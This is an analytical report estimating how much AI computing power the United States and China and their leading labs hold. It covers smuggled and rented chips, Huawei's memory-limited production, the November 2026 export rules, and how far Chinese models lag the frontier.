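Most estimates start from chip sales. Epoch AI used financial reports and company disclosures to estimate that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides them among owners using company filings, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Because chips take time to install, fewer were in use. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were working at the end of 2025 if the delay between sale and use was three months, and 12 million if it was six.

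Customs records show where chips went rather than who bought them, and they are hard to interpret because countries follow different rules. China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships the server to. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears as Taiwanese in China's imports but not among Taiwan's exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does.

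Satellite images help estimate the compute at single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips. The cooling equipment on each building indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. Parked cars and the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in the images suggest that a building is in use. Combined with company disclosures, the images point to about 81,000 H100-equivalents at the site.

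The best evidence of an individual lab's compute is its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, then divides the 1.9 gigawatts by the power each type needs. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and a separate estimate based on OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. In a memo, OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% as large.

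Measuring compute in H100-equivalents favours some chips over others because the unit leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it by the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second. According to Ryan Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 does about five times as much arithmetic on paper as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but about three times as much inference and eight to ten times as much training. Counting Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents may therefore overstate their value for training by a factor of 1.6 to 2 and understate it for inference.

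### Why Epoch AI gives China both 5% and 10%

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says that about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States.

The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out chips from every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei, because Epoch AI built it from sales by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. The customs figure includes chips China makes itself and probably some smuggled ones. In 2024 and 2025, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

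These omissions could roughly account for the difference. Just over 5% of 20 million is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling adds 660,000, and ChinaTalk's figures for Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers add about 200,000. The total is just under 2 million, or nearly 10% of the world's compute. The match may be partly luck, because the customs data run into 2026 and may miss many smuggled chips.

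The United States hosts 72% of the world's compute and China 10%, a ratio of about 7. Parrack estimates a similar ratio of 9. The gap is larger when counted by ownership, partly because American companies also own chips abroad. According to King, the main American cloud providers alone own about 80% of the world total, 15 or 16 times the share that Chinese companies own.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the compute in the country, and at the top of the range, most of China's compute would be smuggled.

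The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts from indictments and news reports about chips that left the legal supply chain, which together cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI then guesses what share of smuggling becomes public, using a range of 10 to 80% with a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This approach gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

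The other approach uses evidence from inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and journalists can talk to dealers. Multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each handles gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, which makes the combined range narrower than either. That range is a little too narrow, because this method treats the errors in the two estimates as independent, even though both rely on several of the same cases and much of the same journalism.

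Nanos and colleagues, of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if the mix of chips is the one Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI's Nvidia chips. It would be 1 million if all the chips were H100s and 1.8 million if they were all newer GB200s.

This is about twice Epoch AI's median, but it also covers most of 2026. Nanos and colleagues also find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for that year. If all of it reached China at the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, it would add about 620,000 to the 660,000 from earlier years, bringing the two estimates close together. Some of those servers may contain no AI chips, though their average price of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests that many do.

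### Chips rented abroad

Chinese firms can also use chips that stay outside China. King puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the truth is probably near the lower figure, which is the total from deals that journalists have reported. The upper figure would require Chinese firms to rent every available chip in the world. Of the 20 million chips sold, about 16 million went to companies that might rent them out. Subtracting the chips that American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and removing other buyers that don't offer cloud services leaves 9 million.

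ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk argues that these chips are too far from the engineers to be suitable for large training runs. That seems wrong, because training needs fast connections between the chips in the data centre, not between the data centre and the engineers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia.

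According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), a US agency was still working out in August 2026 how much compute Chinese firms rent. In October, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) reported a forecast that this rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A new American rule restricted these rentals in November, so the forecast is probably out of date. A follower can lose access to rented chips much faster than it can lose chips it owns.

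ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Legal imports contribute about 460,000, smuggling 450,000, Chinese production 900,000 and rentals 1 million. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known workloads and also got 2.8 million. Its author says the estimate involved a lot of guesswork, so it adds little support for the total.

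### Official Chinese totals

A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaFLOP/s (1,590 billion billion calculations per second) at the end of 2025. Whether this is a lot depends on the precision of the calculations, meaning how many bits each number has. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, half as many at 16 bits, and about 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

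The 1,590 exaFLOP/s in the speech makes more sense as a 16-bit figure than as a 32-bit one. At 16 bits, it would equal 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is not far from independent estimates of the compute inside China. If the United States has 72% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, its total is about 28,500 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits, 14,200 at 16 bits and just under 1,000 at 32 bits. Comparing the Chinese figure with the US 32-bit total would wrongly put China ahead by more than 50%. The mistake is easy to make because Chinese plans use 32-bit figures. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaFLOP/s at that precision for 2025.

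Official totals can also overstate AI compute by including ordinary data centres and supercomputers, which add little to AI research. Lists of known AI data centres understate China's compute because they miss sites that outsiders have not verified. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats such data on China as a lower bound.

### Huawei's production

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the country's largest source of compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Google's chips add to the American total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make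 all year.

Memory is Huawei's main problem. An AI chip needs a constant flow of data, so chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right next to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year. Half will use a slower kind of memory, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and the rest will rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

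With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI expects to approach 100 million. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and this ratio should fall to 11 in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold, because Huawei can't use the most advanced manufacturing processes.

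The 1% figure leaves out smuggled memory and chips with slower memory, so Huawei's actual output could be higher. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get in China in 2028, it would make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured by memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips move data to and from memory. By this measure, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model generates text, so Huawei's chips may be more useful for running automated researchers than for training their successors.

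Epoch AI puts the Horinger data centre's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Horinger draws about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips.

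Legal imports could increase China's supply of compute faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would also exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese firms can use now. But King says that American licences reportedly allow each customer only 75,000 of these chips, so forty customers would have to buy their full allowance to reach three million.

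### How the national gap could change by 2030

Rhodium Group projects the compute gap between the United States and China under looser and stricter American controls. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. The size of the gap in 2030 depends on whether China manages to expand its own chip production.

With looser controls, Chinese firms would openly rent compute from large American cloud companies. The gap would peak at 7 in 2027, then fall to 5 if Chinese production grows slowly or 3 if it grows quickly. With strict enforcement, the American government would stop smuggling and unauthorised rentals and withdraw the licences for H200s. The gap would double from 6 to 12 in 2027, then rise to 17 by 2030 if Chinese production stays weak, or fall to 5 if it grows quickly. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy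 somewhere between the two is most likely.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute could plausibly double suddenly, because smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total. Stricter enforcement can end rentals and stop new deliveries while American compute keeps growing, though it can't recover smuggled chips already in China.

The policies make the most difference if Chinese production is weak, with a gap of 17 under strict enforcement and 5 under looser controls. If production grows quickly, the gaps are 5 and 3. Epoch AI's numbers make the weak case look more likely. Even in its optimistic forecast, Huawei makes 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a quarter of what the United States would receive that year if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028 and 72% of it stayed in America. The gap in total stocks would be wider, because Huawei would have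 made far fewer chips in earlier years. The gap under strict enforcement would be 5 only if other Chinese chipmakers added a great deal or Huawei beat that forecast.

For the same gap, the US would have more power over Chinese compute under looser controls, because much of it would be in data centres run by American companies. The US government could see how much Chinese firms were using and cut them off.

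### From countries to labs

Epoch AI has estimated the compute of five American labs at the end of 2025. OpenAI comes first with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap, and Google DeepMind could have had from 1 million to 2.5 million. Meta's lab had about 1 million and SpaceX's about 600,000.

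These totals include chips that serve customers. OpenAI split its compute evenly between customers and research, which left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research and training, which suggests it used about 710,000 H100-equivalents for them. OpenAI had nearly 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic overall but only about 1.2 times as much for research.

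No Chinese lab publishes comparable figures, and the few clues differ widely. In July 2026, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors appeared online, and The Low Down published parts of it in *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. That is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of OpenAI's compute. But DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, and Ryan Cunningham thinks it still reserves them for its most important training runs.

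The transcript's origin is uncertain, though *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round days after the comments spread. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) cites separate minutes of the meeting, in which Liang called resources the biggest gap with the United States. Liang had a reason to stress how few chips DeepSeek has, because he was raising money to buy more.

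Z.ai's accounts allow a firmer estimate. If Z.ai spent as much on research and development compute in the second half of 2025 as in the first, OpenAI spent about 22 times as much that year. If Z.ai's spending tripled in the second half, the ratio was still 11. Z.ai also made GLM-5.3, the best Chinese model in TasteVal, but ByteDance or Alibaba probably has the most chips of any Chinese lab, given their large rentals in Southeast Asia. So the Chinese lab with the best researcher model need not be the one with the most chips.

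The table shows the compute gap at the end of 2025, first between the countries and finally between projects, in millions of H100-equivalents. It assumes that 72% of the world's 20 million were in the United States and uses ChinaTalk's estimates for China, except in the first row. It also assumes that the Chinese lab with the most compute has 15% of the compute available to Chinese firms, with a plausible range of 7.5 to 30%. For comparison, OpenAI has about 12% of the compute in the United States. The Chinese lab is assumed to put 65% of its compute into research, a larger share than OpenAI, because it has fewer paying customers. Both shares are guesses. The ranges for labs and projects assume that the errors are independent.

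| What is compared | United States | China | Gap | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the US and compute Chinese firms own, without smuggling | 14.4 | 1.1 | 13 | not estimated |
| All compute inside each country | 14.4 | 1.8 | 8 | 5 to 10 |
| Compute in the US and all compute Chinese firms can use | 14.4 | 2.8 | 5 | 3 to 8 |
| Labs with the most compute | 1.74 | 0.42 | 4 | 1.7 to 10 |
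| Research compute of those labs | 0.87 | 0.27 | 3 | 1.3 to 8 |
| OpenAI and a pooled Chinese project | 1.74 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| The same, research only, if the Chinese project serves nobody | 0.87 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

The compute gap between labs is close to Parrack's estimate of 3.5, but the range is so wide that the two labs could have almost equal compute or be as far apart as the two countries. The largest source of error is the share of Chinese compute that one lab controls. An honest disclosure from ByteDance would narrow the range a lot, but better counts of smuggled chips would help only a little.

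The Chinese figures are probably somewhat too high because they include chips that are not yet installed, whereas OpenAI's figure includes only working capacity. If a fifth of the Chinese chips were not yet running, the gap between labs would be fivefold instead of fourfold.

### What pooling would change

The pooled project in the table gets two-thirds of the compute inside China, the share that the AI Futures Project assumed. It gets no rented chips, since the US government could cut those off as soon as it noticed the project. The project would then have nearly as much compute as OpenAI, and more for research if it served no customers.

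About half of the pool would be Chinese chips, and Ryan Cunningham points out that the different makes use incompatible software and connections, so engineers can't simply join them for one training run. They could still use the smaller groups of chips for experiments and inference. If Chinese chips provide only half their rated compute in training, the pool is equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, and OpenAI has 1.9 times as much compute as the pool instead of 1.4 times.

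If both governments gathered two-thirds of the compute in their own countries, one project would have 8 times as much compute as the other, the same ratio as between the countries.

Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple in 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents. To keep the gap at a factor of 4, the largest Chinese lab would have to add about 1.3 million that year. That is more than Huawei's entire output, so the lab would have to buy or rent foreign chips. The pooled project would also fall behind. Even if it received every chip Huawei made in 2026, it would end the year with about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of OpenAI's total.

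## What Chinese labs have done with less compute

American export controls have created a rough, unplanned test of whether a capable follower can keep up while using a fraction of the leader's compute. The test is rough because we can't observe how Chinese labs would have done with unrestricted access to chips, and because the US government changed the rules every year.

### The controls since 2022

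The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on October 7, 2022. It tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and from November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration never enforced. The bureau loosened the controls in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge each application separately.

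Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts this. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence before it takes on such customers. The bureau will decide on licences case by case. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

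Even a small amount of compute counts as "significant". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so to keep renting a million H100-equivalents without licences, Chinese firms would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected sites.

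The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or videos. ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems on a vast scale, and many of the chips they use for this could also train language models. The exemption will therefore be hard to police unless data-centre operators know what their customers are doing.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks smugglers are likely to divert them. American companies building their own data centres there don't need these licences if their suppliers report the shipments. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

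On November 23 the bureau put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters need a licence to sell them anything the export rules cover, and the bureau will normally refuse applications. Six of the seven are Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose imported chips Bloomberg could not fully trace, and its affiliates. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies the seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. The bureau cites a significant risk that these companies will divert chips but does not accuse them of having done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that investigations in Singapore and the United States are continuing.

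The listing may have little direct effect, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Other suppliers' reactions matter more. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping them to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

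Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. They also believe that more smuggled chips reach China through the United States than through any other country, and the new licences for Southeast Asia would not stop those chips.

### A lead of about seven months

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the frontier.

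Other comparisons make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart in performance, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). That could still mean a lead of several months if the best scores rose by only a few per cent in that time. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones. Many Chinese labs release open-weight models, but this comparison is between open and closed models rather than between countries.

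Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and came third on an independent index. Yet on TasteVal, whose tasks are secret, Kimi K3 needed almost twice as much compute as Opus 4.8 to get the same research results. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, and any lab can train its models with well-known tests in mind. A model can also be good at answering questions and writing code without being as good at choosing experiments. The TasteVal comparison is more relevant to automated research, even though it has only eight tasks.

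These figures all describe models that outsiders can use. If an American lab keeps its best model for its own researchers, the true lead is longer than the published one.

### Why the lead is so short

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and nothing leaks, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute should settle about 20 months behind. The actual lead has been just over a third of that, partly because Chinese labs had more compute than the controls were meant to allow, and the leading American labs had much less than their country as a whole. The table applies the lag formula, with the same growth rate, to four ways of counting compute at the end of 2025.

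| Compute counted | Gap | Predicted lag without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the US and chips that Chinese firms own, without smuggling | 13 | 26 months |
| Compute in the US and all compute Chinese firms can use | 5 | 16 months |
| Labs with the most compute | 4 | 14 months |
| Research compute of those labs | 3 | 11 months |

Smuggled and rented chips account for most of the reduction in the predicted lag. Together with the output of China's smaller chipmakers, they shorten it by ten months. The division of American compute among rival companies shortens it by only two months, because Chinese compute is also divided among rival labs. The compute used to serve customers shortens it by another three months, because American labs have more customers.

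This leaves about four months for better engineering and leakage to explain. That remainder could easily be much larger or zero, because the two labs' research compute might differ by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 8, which gives a lag of 3 to 21 months. The formula also gives only the level at which a lag would eventually stabilize, and four years of changing controls may be too short for that to happen. The seven-month lead therefore does not prove that Chinese labs depended on American ideas or that they did better research.

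### Efficient engineering

Chan describes efficiency as far more central to Chinese labs' research than to American labs', largely out of necessity. Chinese labs' models rely on mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long texts by comparing each word with only some of the others. Moonshot built a different attention system that can handle a million tokens at once. Both Moonshot and Alibaba store each number in their models in 4 bits instead of the usual 8 or 16, which makes the models cheaper to run, though some researchers have found that it also makes models less accurate.

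Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7 to 11. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local services company, used this design for LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active at a time. Ryan Cunningham estimates that training it took about 10²⁵ calculations, and that using every parameter for every word would have taken 33 times as many. That ratio is much larger than the true saving, because a model that used all its parameters would also be more capable.

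Several of these methods reduce the compute needed to run a model more than the compute needed to train it, but they still help with research. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, most of the compute now goes on generating the answers. A lab that halves the compute needed to run its model can therefore generate twice as many answers on the same chips. DeepSeek's updated V4 Flash, released around the end of July 2026, has the same design and size as the April version and improved only through more of this later training. DeepSeek says the updated model beats the preview version of the larger V4 Pro on several tests of coding and agent work.

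These methods offset the American compute advantage only if American labs don't use them too. American labs have used mixture-of-experts designs for years and are moving to 4-bit numbers. Chinese labs also publish much of what they discover, along with their models, so their rivals can copy whatever works.

Publication may also have helped Chinese labs avoid duplicating each other's research. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention without running the experiments behind it. American labs keep more of their methods secret, so several of them may each use compute to discover the same thing. If Chinese labs waste less compute in this way, they have some of the advantages of a pooled national project without pooling their chips. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

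### Training on American models' outputs

American companies complain about distillation more than any other form of leakage. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and several other Chinese labs of collecting its models' outputs on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns, in which networks of accounts hid who was making the requests. By April 2026 the three companies were sharing information to stop the campaigns.

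Distillation cannot replace the main stage of training, because it yields far too little text. MiniMax extracted 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each ran to 2,000 tokens, they would come to 26 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 35 trillion on which Meituan trained LongCat. The follower therefore still needs enough chips to train a strong model of its own first. Distillation is more useful afterwards, when a lab teaches the model to reason, write code or carry out long tasks, because a fairly small number of good examples can then make a large difference. It also saves the follower some of the experiments it would need to produce such examples itself.

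A second limit is that the follower can copy only what the leader's released models can do. By the time it has gathered a model's outputs and trained on them, the leader is working on something better. Distillation can therefore shorten the follower's lag but cannot eliminate it by itself.

Chan considers the campaigns serious but says they can improve models only so much and do not fully explain China's progress. As evidence, Chan cites published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. These are good evidence that Chinese labs can do original work, but they don't show how far behind the labs would be without distillation. No one has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without American outputs, which would measure this directly.

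### Several causes at once

The explanations are hard to separate because the factors behind them changed together. Since 2022, Chinese companies have rented more chips abroad, smugglers have brought in more, and the labs have improved their methods and collected more outputs from American models. Some of these factors also depend on one another. For example, smuggling chips makes distillation more useful, because a lab needs chips to train on copied outputs.

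Money is another cause of the compute gap. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chinese start-ups have even less to spend than Alibaba. Without export controls, Chinese labs would have had more compute, but probably still much less than American labs.

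Beijing's own policy also caused some of the shortage. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government urged companies to use Chinese chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Those chips equal more than a fifth of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese firms can use. Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s to China, although it had some export licences.

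The greatest limitation of this record is that people did most of the research during these years. China has plenty of good AI researchers, and export controls could not take them away, so the record shows only how a follower does when it is short of chips but not of research labour. AI agents began to do a large share of the work at American labs only in 2026, so at most about a year of the evidence comes from a period in which a shortage of chips also means a shortage of research labour.

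If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast, Chinese labs would have had to double their speed just to stay seven months behind. If they have done so, either they are gaining more from leakage than before or they are also using AI to accelerate their research. The published comparisons cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What scarcity has cost the labs

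The most candid account of the shortage is a leaked transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's July 2026 meeting with investors. Nobody outside the meeting can be sure the transcript is accurate. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated to see confidential discussions become public, which suggests that the meeting took place but doesn't confirm any particular sentence in the transcript.

Ryan Cunningham checked the transcript's technical claims against what is known about the chips. Cunningham finds Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip reasonable for running models, but puts it at eight to ten Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip for training a frontier model. At that ratio, DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would be equal to 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's.

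Those chips could probably serve all of DeepSeek's paying customers. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to the smaller V4 Flash model, compared with demand of 3 to 10 trillion. They could also do much of the later training. This would free DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for the main training stage, where Huawei's chips are weakest. Huawei chips did some of V4's training, according to Reuters, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has disclosed which part.

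Meituan trained its LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips. The company says it used more than 50,000, which Cunningham considers plausible. Each chip had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, and memory became the main bottleneck. Meituan's engineers divided the work among the chips in six ways and moved part of the model into a large table that takes little calculation to use. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days. The model performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, so the run shows that a large cluster of Chinese chips can train a working model, but not that it can train a frontier model.

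Training a model like Kimi K3 would be harder. Cunningham estimates that the final run would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on breakdowns and efficiency. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory finish in about five days.

A lab can tolerate a six-week delay on a single run, but Cunningham notes that the final run may be a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. If the whole project uses five times the compute of the final run, it would occupy the 50,000 Huawei chips for eight months and the GB300s for less than one month. Both labs have the same number of chips in this comparison, but an American lab would normally have more. A Chinese lab can avoid some of the delay by trying fewer ideas or copying ones that others have tested, and leakage saves the most time by reducing this experimentation.

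After the November rule, large Chinese companies began to say publicly how having less compute could hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to compute. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Executives may overstate such problems to prepare investors for bad news, or understate them to avoid looking weak, but both companies named specific plans that could suffer.

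### After November 2026

Chinese labs now face several losses at once. American companies are trying to block distillation, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s in China, and the November rules threaten smuggling and rentals. Rentals are probably the largest loss. An analyst at Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, close to the roughly one third that ChinaTalk's figures imply.

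Kok and colleagues report that bankers have already paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Chinese labs to release new models much more slowly and the effects to worsen over the coming months. Chinese factories can't quickly make up the shortfall. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers are waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

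Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be only two months more than the average lag since 2023 and one month more than CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose Chinese firms lose every chip they rent abroad and replace none of them, which cuts their compute from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million. Using the exponents on compute from the online debate about algorithmic progress, their research would slow to about 83% of its previous speed if people do it, or 71% if AI systems do. A lab that had stayed seven months behind would be 9 to 10.5 months behind after a year. Under the lag formula, the gap would eventually grow by a little over four months. It would grow further if distillation or smuggling fell at the same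 time. But Washington may grant many licences, and chips that Chinese tenants in Malaysia lose may reach other Chinese customers.

Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with the compute shortage because they invested early in data centres and hardware inside China. Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, since they would have to rent compute from rivals. Moonshot made Kimi K3, so the shortage could hurt one of China's best labs more than weaker ones with more chips.

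A compute shortage could also push talented researchers and chips into fewer companies. China would lose some variety of ideas, but its largest lab would be closer in size to the American ones. This would be a partial version of the pooling that the AI Futures Project imagined, caused by scarcity rather than government order.

If the lag grows in 2027, the cause will be unclear, because distilling models and getting chips will both have become harder in the same few months. The timing could provide some evidence, since blocking distillation should affect Chinese models fairly soon, while a chip shortage should show up later, when the large training runs it prevented would have finished.

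### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

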